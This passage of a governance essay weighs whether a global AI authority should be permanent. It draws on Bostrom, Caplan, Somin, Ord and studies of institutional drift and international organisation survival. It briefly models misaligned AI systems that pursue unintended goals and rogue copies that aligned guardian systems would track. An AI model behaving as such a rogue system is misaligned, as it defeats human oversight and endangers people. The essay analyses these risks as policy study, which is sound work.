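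One objection is that somebody still has to enforce the constitution against a great power that breaks it. Without enforcement, the constitution is only a promise. Any body able to enforce it would be a world authority, and whether that authority is permanent would depend on whether anyone can amend the rules.

### A weapon that anyone can copy

Suppose an AI system could help anyone kill millions of people, ran on an ordinary computer, and was easy to copy, and nobody knew of a defence against it. Bostrom would call this a Type-1 vulnerability. It would last as long as people had computers and copies of the system.

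Mutual restraint would not be enough in this case. Deudney's union depends on governments watching a small amount of rare material, and governments would not be the main danger here. Defensive technology is assumed to fail, at least at first. Research on making AI safe would not solve the problem either, because the system might do exactly what its user asked. A constitution could forbid people to own such a system, but enforcing the ban would require somebody to find the owners.

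That leaves very thorough policing in every country. Bostrom argues that with a weapon like this it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse, including one that refused because its constitution protected privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. This is the strongest case for a worldwide authority, which would have to last as long as the danger did.

To keep people safe, a permanent authority would also have to stop almost every attempt at mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. If each tried once and the authority stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight would still succeed. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the authority could miss only about one attempt in 76,000.

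Suppose a global authority polices AI perfectly while it exists, but states can remove it. It has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each century, and states need five years to rebuild it. Without it, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20 per cent a year. A collapse would then lead to catastrophe about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), which adds a risk of nearly 7 per cent a century. Humanity would have only about a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries. An authority that never collapsed and never went wrong would raise that to 100 per cent. People could tolerate short gaps in protection if the danger were milder, but at this level of risk even a five-year gap is too dangerous.

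The result depends on how often a removable authority would collapse. People who had seen the weapon used would probably want to keep the authority, but their great-grandchildren might wonder why inspectors were still reading their files. Deudney worries about similar forgetting with nuclear weapons. He proposes teaching every generation about them, and even suggests occasionally setting one off in a remote place, with the responsible leaders sitting as close as is safe. Nobody could safely arrange a similar demonstration of an AI system that kills millions.

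Even this case does not quite show that the authority must be permanent. There is no known defence today, but somebody may find one in fifty or five hundred years. The authority should be very hard to close until then, but once a defence exists, somebody outside the authority should be able to close it.

### A danger that AI systems can guard against

Suppose instead that the main danger comes from misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that aligned systems can keep them in check. The aligned systems detect break-ins, fix vulnerable software, trace rogue copies and design treatments for new diseases. They have more computing power than the rogue systems because governments and companies willingly run them. Once enough aligned systems are working, a new rogue system is a manageable problem.

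The guardians would have to be trustworthy, keep improving, and be ready before a rogue system became too strong to stop. Until they were ready, the world would need restraint, which a temporary authority would be well suited to provide. Mutual restraint between the leading countries might be enough if only a few of them could build such systems. Once the guardians were ready, defensive technology of the kind Buterin favours would provide most of the protection.

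If the guardians take thirty years to get working, and the other assumptions from the copyable weapon case still hold, a removable authority has about a 3 per cent chance of collapsing in that time. Two-thirds of collapses end in catastrophe, so making the authority permanent would improve humanity's chances of avoiding catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. The improvement was about 50 points with the copyable weapon because the danger lasted ten centuries, although the authority was just as fragile.

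A defender of permanence might reply that the guardians are themselves a permanent authority. That would be true if one system protected everybody and nobody could switch it off, which is close to the "supersingleton" that Torres proposes, but not if many countries and companies ran their own guardians and could replace them. Protection would still have to continue indefinitely, as it does with vaccines and fire brigades, but no single body would have to be permanent. The guardians might still share a hidden flaw, especially if they were all derived from a few models.

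People setting up an authority would not know which of these dangers they faced. If they put the chance of the copyable weapon at 10 per cent and of the guardable danger at 90 per cent, then on these invented numbers, making the authority permanent would improve humanity's chances over ten centuries by about 7 percentage points. Permanence would be worth having only if the chance that an unremovable authority went irreparably wrong in that time was lower than 7 per cent. If the two dangers were equally likely, the limit would be about 26 per cent.

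## Why permanence could make a mistake unrecoverable

Every institution makes mistakes, so the chance that a permanent authority would go irreparably wrong depends largely on what could correct them. As Bostrom points out, ordinary states can turn bad too, but when a singleton does, the whole civilisation is affected. In a world of many states, the damage from one bad government is limited because competitors may overtake it, neighbours may intervene or invade, and its people may emigrate. New ideas and technologies may also reach it from abroad, and the example of a better-run country may inspire its people to reform or revolt. None of this can help against a bad singleton, because there are no independent states outside its control.

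A global AI authority would leave states in place, so it would remove only some of these corrections. A family could still move from Brazil to Canada, but would find the same AI rules there. Moving would make less difference as more of life came to depend on AI.

A permanent global AI authority could fail because its founders got the rules wrong, because later officials abused their power, or because people could no longer discover that the rules were wrong.

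### Errors in the founding rules

China's planned economy is an example of a founding error that neighbours helped correct. After 1949 the Communist Party brought farms and factories under state control, and by the late 1970s China was much poorer than Japan, Taiwan or Singapore. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978. Over the next few years his government let farmers sell part of their crops and opened special zones to foreign companies. China's leaders made these changes without being invaded, because they could see that other systems produced more.

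The founders of an AI authority might make a similar mistake by banning all systems above a certain level of capability when a narrower rule would have been just as safe. Suppose the banned systems would have found cures for several common diseases. If one country stayed outside the ban, people elsewhere would see its patients being cured and realize what they were missing. Under a worldwide ban, nobody would have the cures or know how much harm the ban was doing.

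In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, Ilya Somin (2017) makes a broader version of this argument. He names three dangers of world government, starting with the most likely and ending with the worst: less diversity and competition between states, the loss of any chance to escape by emigrating, and global despotism. Somin favours free trade and open borders, so his objection does not come from nationalism.

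In his updated version for the Cato Institute, Somin explains why elections might not make up for the loss of emigration. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy. He expects people to make better-informed choices when they "foot vote," or decide where to live, because that decision will change their own lives. He also thinks voters would understand a world government's policies even less well than they understand their own country's.

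Still, permanence matters less for mistakes made at the founding than for other failures. The authority's rules could be easy to revise, and honest officials would have no strong reason to keep a rule that was plainly doing harm. But they would need to find out about the harm and be willing to act on it.

### Abuse by those in charge

*Stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts how the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. The killing ended when the army of a rival state, Vietnam, drove them from the capital in January 1979. Vietnam acted mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking across the border. That September, the UN General Assembly, the nearest thing to a world authority, still voted to let the Khmer Rouge government keep Cambodia's seat.

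No rival could overthrow an authority strong enough to withstand every army. Somin adds that deterrence would disappear too. A world government with the only nuclear weapons could threaten a rebellious city with them, and nobody could threaten to retaliate. An AI authority might be in a similar position if it alone could run the most capable systems, which it might need in order to catch people who broke the rules. Corrupt officials could use those systems to spy on opponents or cripple a hostile government's computers. An authority that only inspected chips and data centres would be less dangerous, but it would probably be too weak to be permanent.

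Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the chance of this happening within a century at 37 per cent, but it is 63 per cent; 37 per cent is the chance that the government stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and a well-designed body might do much better. But any constant risk of dictatorship adds up over the centuries, as does the risk of a lapse under a removable authority.

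Over long periods, how easily people can recover matters most. Suppose that each year an authority serving its purpose has a chance *c* of being captured, and a captured one has a chance *k* of returning to that purpose. In the long run it will spend a fraction *c*/(*c* + *k*) of its time captured. If *c* is 1 per cent and *k* is 5 per cent, so that a dictatorship lasts twenty years on average, the fraction is about 17 per cent. If losing outside help reduced *k* to 0.1 per cent, the fraction would be about 91 per cent. Permanence need not reduce *k* to zero, because people inside the authority might still overthrow a dictator. But it would remove several of the ways people have recovered from bad governments in the past.

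### Losing the ability to discover the error

In 1948, with Stalin's approval, the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences endorsed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on traits they had acquired from their surroundings. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and many biologists who disagreed with him lost their jobs. Geneticists abroad worked out the structure of DNA and bred better maize. By the mid-1960s Soviet biology was so far behind that Lysenko's critics could push him aside. If Stalin had ruled the world, those critics would have had no foreign results to point to.

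In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom warns that a world government could be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative that could be better, and political progress could end for good. He also worries that constant surveillance would make people more guarded and conventional, leaving fewer willing to question the rules.

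An AI authority would be especially prone to this failure because its job is to prevent certain experiments. If it banned a training method it wrongly believed was dangerous, nobody could legally run the test that would prove it wrong. It might also approve a design with a hidden flaw. If every country adopted that design, none would be using a different one for comparison.

All of this could happen under honest officials. People may try to get rid of rulers they know are corrupt, but they have no reason to try to change a rule if they haven't noticed its harm.

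### Caplan's argument about totalitarianism

The best-known argument that a world tyranny could last is the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat*, published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Caplan calls a government totalitarian if it tries to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers, as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's did. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians. Caplan thinks they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to change how people behaved.

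The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Caplan notes, in draft extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power there in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng allowed the Chinese to lead more normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or the world was lucky.

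His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Totalitarian regimes have ended because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders relaxed the system.
2. The new leaders lost faith in the system partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better.
3. A regime could hide the outside world from its future leaders, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals.
4. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders safely and would never face a foreign army.
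5. Totalitarianism could therefore last much longer under a world government than it ever has before.

New technology could make the problem worse. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites drugs that extend a dictator's life and lie detectors that expose officials who are not true believers. In Econlib's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan argues that governments with control over babies' genes could breed a population docile enough to make totalitarianism stable.

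In his chapter, Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. He therefore attributes almost all of the risk to political unification. He warns that uniting the world against some exaggerated danger could be worse than the danger itself, though in a later Econlib post he says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

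Caplan admits that his estimate involves guesswork. It rests on a few twentieth-century regimes and his judgement about future technology, not on a model or a data set. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of truly perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than 5 per cent. Its later article puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, based on a simple calculation that it calls very uncertain. That is closer to Caplan's figure than it looks, because a 5 per cent risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5 per cent a century.

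The second step is the weakest. Stalin's successors had a reason to end the terror, since it had killed many of their colleagues and could have killed them next. The leaders of a world tyranny might feel the same fear. Contact with freer countries also does not always bring a regime down. North Korea borders a rich democracy, yet the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice. But Caplan's point about foreign armies is hard to dispute, since without them the Nazi regime would probably have lasted beyond 1945.

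Caplan is also writing about a world government that could control everyday life. An AI inspectorate would begin with far less power, so a defender of permanence can fairly say that his 25 per cent figure does not apply to it. Caplan would answer that fascist and communist movements gained their powers by persuading people that a grave danger required great sacrifices. An authority created to prevent human extinction could make the same claim in every emergency.

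### Ord's dystopias and Kant's despotism

Toby Ord sorts the dystopias from which humanity might never recover by whether the people living in them want them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its will on everyone else, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants to live that way, but people cannot coordinate to change it, perhaps because anyone who changed course alone would lose out to competitors. In a desired dystopia, most people are content because they do not realise what is wrong. Ord's examples include a world permanently committed to one fundamentalist religion and a world where people never recognise some terrible injustice.

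Abuse of a permanent authority could lead to what Ord classifies as an enforced dystopia, and losing the ability to notice errors could lead to a desired one. But an authority could also prevent an undesired dystopia by stopping the competition that causes it.

He also counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, though it does not have to last for millions of years. If it ended, the odds of collapse or extinction rather than recovery would have to be much higher than they were before it began. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years but left humanity's prospects intact would be a dark age by this standard. Caplan's estimate is therefore not an estimate of existential risk, and critics of permanence have to show that people would be unable to recover even after the authority had ended.

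People feared a world despotism long before AI. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a world of separate states, even with the constant danger of war, was better than one power that had absorbed the others. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result would be a "soulless despotism" that destroyed the seeds of goodness and finally collapsed into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary league of free republics.

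People often cite Kant against a permanent world government. He expected such a government to become a despotism and then collapse because it was too large to govern. In 1795, when he was writing, a governor's letter could take months to cross an ocean, whereas an authority with modern surveillance could watch the whole planet at once. If technology has removed the limit that Kant relied on, the despotism would be worse than he feared, because it would not collapse as he expected.

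### What people in 1700 would have made permanent

Another argument against permanence is that it could make a mistake unrecoverable even if nobody behaves badly. In 1669 the eight Englishmen who owned the colony of Carolina issued its Fundamental Constitutions, which the philosopher John Locke, their secretary, helped to draft. The constitutions gave every free man "absolute power and authority" over his slaves, prohibited all commentary on their contents, and were to remain unalterable forever.

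These people were not especially intolerant for their time. Their constitution let any seven people who agreed on a religion form a church, which was more freedom than English law gave. The settlers never fully accepted the document, and the owners rewrote it several times before it fell out of use. If the owners had been able to enforce it permanently, slavery would still be legal in Carolina, and nobody there would be allowed to publish a criticism of the clause.

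Cases like this are the basis for the argument from moral ignorance. Thoughtful people in 1700 accepted slavery, gave husbands control of their wives' property and hanged people for blasphemy. Most people now think these were serious wrongs. Moral progress is very unlikely to have finished by the time the founders of an AI authority write its charter, so the charter would probably contain something that later generations would consider terrible. If nobody could change it, those generations would have to live with it.

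*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists the spread of universal human rights, decolonisation, environmentalism and the animal rights movement among the moral and political developments of the past century. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, leaving institutions too little time to learn by trial and error. Founders who wrote a permanent charter during that decade might have to settle the rights of digital minds before people had thought about them properly.

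AI could also make the charter last far longer than any human constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse list value lock-in among the major challenges that advanced AI would bring. In a 2022 report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an AI-run institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers created it and gave it the means to defend itself. Such a system would not die or retire, and 80,000 Hours notes that digital error correction could help keep its goals constant. A world constitution enforced this way could preserve the moral mistakes written into it long after everyone had recognised them.

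Moral change is not always progress, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list for the twentieth century also includes the spread of fascism and state communism. If people in 1900 could have permanently outlawed genocide, they would have had good reason to do it. The argument is therefore strongest against detailed rules and rules on questions people still dispute. It is much weaker against a ban on building weapons that could kill everybody, which most people in 1700 would have supported too. But officials would still have to decide which AI systems counted as such weapons, and a permanent authority would make those decisions hard to challenge too.

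### Thiel's political objection

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made a political version of the objection in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. He said that people's default answer to existential risks is some form of world government. For AI, he imagined an authority that controlled all the world's computers and recorded every keystroke. He doubted that this would be better than the danger it was supposed to prevent.

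Thiel puts the choice in Christian terms, as one between Armageddon and the Antichrist. He thinks the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising people peace and safety. He gave private lectures on the subject in San Francisco that autumn. According to the *Washington Post*, which obtained recordings, he described a present-day Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, and named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples.

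Thiel's political claim, which does not depend on the theology, is that fear of catastrophe is the best tool a would-be tyrant could have, because people will give up almost anything to survive. Caplan made much the same point in 2008, but Thiel puts more weight on stagnation and expects a world government built on fear to stop technological progress as well as suppress dissent.

This is a good reason to examine what an authority could do in an emergency and who could declare one. But the emergencies could still be real, and Thiel himself accepts that some existential risks are. Even without a world authority, any government or company with enough power could misuse surveillance and AI. Douthat suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist might find Palantir's technology very useful, and Thiel said that this was not what he was working towards.

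### How defenders of permanence can reply

Extinction is as irreversible as the worst tyranny, so critics who reject a permanent authority because its failures would be irreversible must also weigh the risk of a fatal lapse in protection without one. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot settle the question. The risk of a fatal lapse is a strong argument against having no authority at all. It is a weaker argument against an authority that states could remove only with great difficulty, unless they would probably remove it too early and fail to replace it in time.

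Defenders can also argue that somebody will lock in humanity's future anyway, perhaps the winner of a race to superintelligence. If so, refusing to create a permanent authority might leave the decision to the most ruthless competitor. Bostrom similarly warns that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes be costly and risky.

Whether a permanent authority reduces the risk of a terrible lock-in depends partly on how likely lock-in is without one. To take invented numbers, suppose that without the authority there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody locks in humanity's future, and a 60 per cent chance that the result is terrible if they do. That makes the risk 18 per cent. Creating the authority makes some kind of lock-in certain, so it reduces the risk only if the authority has less than an 18 per cent chance of turning out terribly. If lock-in were almost inevitable anyway, the authority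 would only have to be better than the likely alternative. Its defenders therefore need to argue that lock-in is likely, not just possible.

Another weakness of the reply is that anyone who wants to rule the world can use it. Two rival powers could each sincerely believe that they had to entrench their own rules first, which would speed up the race. An authority that nobody could remove would also strongly attract the kind of person it was supposed to stop. The reply does support an authority strong enough to prevent anyone else from taking permanent control, but it leaves open whether the authority itself should be permanent.

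Finally, a good authority could protect diversity within its borders. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might choose to maintain a range of different societies so that people could learn from one another. He also thinks a singleton would not necessarily be rigid and bureaucratic. Somin accepts that a world government might make it easier to move between countries. An AI authority could allow a few countries to try looser rules under close inspection and publish the results.

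This would help to correct many founding errors and make ignorance less likely. But it would not help with the most dangerous experiments, which the authority would have to ban everywhere because one failure could kill everyone. Somin also doubts that such protections would last, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time despite federal constitutions, especially during crises. People in those countries can at least move abroad, which would be impossible under a permanent global authority. The diversity would survive only as long as the authority's leaders wanted it to, and they would have the most reason to end it once other societies began to show that the leaders were wrong.

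## How long-lived institutions drift from their mandates

An authority can start with good rules and honest officials and still stop doing its job. Mission drift is an institution's gradual departure from its founding purpose without anybody formally deciding to change it. A permanent authority makes people safer only while it keeps guarding against the danger that justified it, so its defenders have to explain what would keep it doing that for centuries.

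Other changes can look like drift. Suppose the authority's charter tells it to prevent AI systems that could cause human extinction:

- If developers got their allies onto its board and the board then waived the limits, that would be capture.
- If member states voted to relax the limits under the charter's own procedure, that would be lawful reform, even if it was unwise.
- If the authority also began to police AI-written propaganda, its mandate would have grown. It might still do its original job as well as before.
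- If inspectors began to announce their visits in advance, then accepted the developers' own test results, and after thirty years checked almost nothing, that would be drift. Nobody would have changed a rule or meant any harm.

In practice, one of these changes can lead to another. An inspectorate that has grown lax is easier to capture, and an inspectorate given twenty new tasks may neglect its original one.

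### Staff, funders and members

People who work for an institution also want secure jobs, promotion and interesting work, and these wishes can pull the institution away from its purpose. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, cites a consultants' report that the secretariat of CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, had trouble filling its senior posts and that young recruits tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs. Gray attributes this partly to the secretariat's location in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when the organisation began but later became poor and violent, a change the founders could hardly have foreseen. An AI authority would face a different version of the problem, because the companies it inspected could pay its best inspectors far more than it could. An inspector who hoped to join one of them might not want a reputation for being difficult.

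Institutions also change to please the people they depend on. The classic study is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) by the sociologist Philip Selznick, who spent about a year at the Tennessee Valley Authority during the Second World War, interviewing officials and reading files. Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. The agency prided itself on working through local institutions, so it handed much of its farming programme to the state agricultural colleges. These had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly served better-off farmers.

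The arrangement gave the TVA powerful allies while private electricity companies were fighting it, but it also gave those allies a say in what the agency did. The TVA had planned to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs for conservation, but backed away from the plan when the farming interests objected. It also sided with them against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to ward off a threat to its survival.

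Selznick studied one agency, so his book shows how drift can happen but not how often it does. For an AI authority, the governments of the United States and China would be the equivalent of the Farm Bureau, since they could refuse to let inspectors in. A defender of permanence can fairly reply that an authority nobody could remove would not need to bargain for support, but it would probably make some bargains while becoming that strong.

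### Rules and vague words

Officials who get credit for following rules can come to treat the rules as the goal. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton called this the displacement of goals. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, complain that scholars had explained why states create international organizations but paid little attention to whether the organizations then do what their creators intended. Building on Max Weber's analysis of bureaucracy, they argue that these organizations have power of their own because states defer to their expertise and apparent impartiality. But relying on expertise and general rules can also lead them away from their mandates.

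Their later book *Rules for the World* (2004) applies this to Rwanda. When the genocide began in April 1994, the UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country. To make peacekeeping work, UN officials had adopted rules that required peacekeepers to stay neutral and to operate only where the warring sides consented. Barnett and Finnemore argue that officials at headquarters therefore saw the killing as a return to civil war, in which the UN had no place. On 21 April the Security Council cut the force to 270. The rules were only part of the cause, because the United States and other members also wanted to avoid another intervention after the disaster in Somalia.

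An AI authority could fail less dramatically, by enforcing an outdated limit on training computation. If better algorithms made much smaller training runs dangerous, its inspectors could report full compliance with the old limit every year without protecting anyone.

Vague wording also lets institutions drift, because officials can change what a rule requires without changing its text. The UN refugee agency is supposed to help refugees go home only if their return is voluntary. That word stayed in the rule, but Barnett and Finnemore describe how staff gradually gave less weight to what refugees said they wanted and more to the agency's own view of whether their home country had become safe enough. In the mid-1990s, the agency helped send around 200,000 Rohingya back from Bangladesh to Burma, and critics doubted that many of them had freely chosen to go.

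The meaning of "human control" in an AI charter could drift in the same way, in small steps. At first it might mean that a person approves each important decision, later that a person could step in, and eventually that the company has a written policy on stepping in.

### New goals for old institutions

Institutions rarely close after achieving their goals. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, better known as the March of Dimes. It paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which researchers declared safe and effective in April 1955. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962.

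The sociologist David Sills interviewed volunteers in the foundation's local chapters for *The Volunteers* (1957), before the foundation had announced what it would do next. He found that many valued the organisation for more than its fight against polio, and he expected it to find a new goal. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis, and it now works on the health of mothers and babies.

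The March of Dimes' leaders changed its goal openly, so this was not drift in the strict sense, and the change did a lot of good. But it shows how strongly a working organisation tends to continue. If the danger from AI passed, a permanent authority would still have its staff, its equipment and a right to enter every large data centre in the world. Donors who disliked the March of Dimes' new cause could stop giving, but nobody outside a permanent AI authority could do anything comparable.

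An institution can also take on new goals before it has met its original one. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, described this in her 2001 Foreign Affairs essay, *The World Bank's Mission Creep*. The Bank began in 1944 as a lender for post-war rebuilding and development. It later took on poverty, the environment, corruption and so many other problems that Einhorn doubted anyone could manage it. Her evidence is her experience as an insider, not a measured comparison. Member governments also requested or approved many of the new tasks, so much of what she describes is growth of the mandate rather than drift from it. But officials with too many priorities have to neglect some, and they can do so without any formal decision.

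Institutions sometimes improve by leaving their original purpose behind. Gray gives the example of ECOWAS, which West African states founded in 1975 to integrate their economies. It never did much to free trade. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and many people now consider its peacekeeping arrangements the most effective in Africa. West Africans probably gained from the change, but a body founded to prevent human extinction could not make up for abandoning that purpose by becoming good at something else.

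### How long organisations and states last

Political scientists have good figures on whether organisations survive, which is a separate question from whether they keep to their mandates. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within two decades of their founding.

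Members dissolved 58 of these organisations outright, and successors replaced another 61. Forty merged with other bodies, 48 lapsed through inactivity, and only four ended because their founding treaties expired. The endings were concentrated in certain periods. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organisations ended, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. A later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, finds that outside shocks are a leading cause.

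Some of her results are encouraging for a global AI authority. European regional bodies were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, and organisations with more members tended to last longer. *The Death of Major International Organizations* also finds that states dissolve major bodies far less often than minor ones, although it identifies 21 major bodies dissolved since 1815. The authority's subject might make it less likely to last. Technical organisations had low death rates, and states often replaced those that closed. Security organisations had higher death rates and usually had no successor. An AI authority would use technical methods for a security purpose, so it is hard to say which record is the better guide.

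A few very old bodies have stayed close to their original task. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, which the Congress of Vienna created in 1815, still regulates shipping on the river. Its mandate is narrow, and shippers would complain within days if the commission stopped working. An AI authority would get no such warning, because a lax inspectorate would look much like a vigilant one until something went badly wrong.

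Gray's study shows how much a simple count of survivors can hide. She examined 70 organisations that had promised free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013, and sorted them into three groups:

| Condition | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Meets, and members trade at least as much as predicted | about 52% |
| Zombie | Still operates, but members trade less than predicted | nearly 38% |
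| Dead | No visible activity | about 10% |

The predictions come from a standard economic model that estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a shared border or language. By this measure, 38 of the 90 surviving organisations (about 42 per cent) were zombies. Making an authority permanent would keep it from dying but could leave it a zombie.

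The measure is rough because trade may fall short for reasons that no secretariat can control, and an organisation that does well at something else, as ECOWAS did, can still count as a zombie. In a policy brief for the UN University, Gray has since suggested comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. Outsiders could do this for an AI authority, but counting its inspections would not show whether its inspectors would recognise a dangerous model.

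Gray also finds that organisations are more likely to stay active if they attract good staff and have the freedom to make policy. But Barnett and Finnemore trace drift to the same independence, which officials may use for purposes the founders never intended. Anyone designing an authority has to weigh this risk against the chance that officials will achieve little if member states control them closely.

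States offer a longer record than organisations do. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied premodern states using methods developed for death in living things and failure in machines. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. Their sample covered 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The levelling off allowed a few states to last much longer than the rest, whereas almost nobody lives far beyond 100 because a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years.

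Scheffer and colleagues list several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. They did not test which was responsible. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 ancient empires found no ageing, meaning that an empire was as likely to fall at 20 years old as at 200.

A state can also end in several ways. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) describes more than 440 state lifespans and warns that the dates are rough. Some end dates mark a complete collapse, but others mark a new ruling family in China or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Roman law and roads outlasted the republic, so a state could "end" in these data while many of its institutions carried on.

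### A body without rivals

None of these samples includes a body that nobody could remove. Every international organisation in them had members who could leave or stop paying, and nearly every state had neighbours who might invade. A permanent authority would by definition face none of these threats, so the figures probably overstate how likely it is to end, and they are little help in estimating how likely it is to drift from its mandate.

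The lack of rivals could make drift either more or less likely. Gray expects organisations with similar aims in the same region to weaken one another by competing for staff and money. A single AI authority would not have that problem, and talented people who wanted to work on AI safety in government would have an obvious place to go. But competition also removes institutions that have stopped being useful. States closed or replaced many of the 218 dead organisations because they no longer wanted them. If a permanent authority with no competitors became a zombie, it could carry on indefinitely.

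The decline Scheffer and colleagues describe might also continue inside an institution that nobody could overthrow. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the study, says that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. If he is right, protecting an ageing institution from outside shocks would keep it in place without improving its internal condition.

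### The arithmetic of fidelity

If a permanent authority has a 1 per cent chance each decade of losing its purpose for good, the chance that it still has its purpose after a thousand years (a hundred decades) is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The same formula gives the chance of surviving a constant risk of catastrophe.

| Chance of losing the purpose each decade | Still faithful after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
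|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |

A 1 per cent chance per decade that the authority drifts from its mandate would be very low by ordinary standards. An official who worked there for forty years would have only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it drift. But for the authority to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping to its mandate for a thousand years, the founders would have to reduce the risk to about 0.1 per cent a decade.

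They could never confirm from experience that they had succeeded. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, they would need to observe similar institutions for a combined total of about 28,000 years without any of them losing its purpose. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data include 24 organisations from before 1900, of which 11 were still operating in 2015. Even if all 11 had been founded in 1815 and had never drifted, they would have provided only 2,200 years of evidence.

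In the earlier illustration, an authority that never ended gave humanity a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries. If that authority had a 1 per cent chance each decade of drifting until it was useless, humanity's chance would fall to about 69 per cent, almost the same as if the authority had a 10 per cent chance each century of closing for good. States could recover much of the loss by replacing a useless authority with a working one, but they would have to notice that it had become useless, and the Rhine comparison suggests that would be hard.

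These calculations hold only if an authority that drifts from its purpose never returns to it. As with capture, the long-run result depends heavily on how easily the authority can recover. Governments can push an ordinary organisation back to its task by threatening its budget, but a permanent authority would have to reform itself.

The chance of drift might also change over time. If it rose from 1 to 3 per cent a decade over the first two centuries and then levelled off, as the risk to premodern states did, the authority would have about a 6 per cent chance of still being faithful to its mandate after a thousand years. Faster technological change could have a similar effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, and they point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that many institutions would keep their old timetables. American regulators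 held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give 15 days' notice. If each decade of such progress strained a mandate as much as a century does now, the authority's chance of still being faithful could fall to 37 per cent within a hundred years.

### Could AI hold a mandate steady?

These figures describe institutions that people run. The 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the intellectual work that people do, could remove most of the causes of drift.

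The founders could record their aims in far more detail than a charter allows. They might also preserve an AI system that could explain those aims. Later officials could consult it about cases that nobody had foreseen, so a phrase such as "human control" would keep its original meaning.

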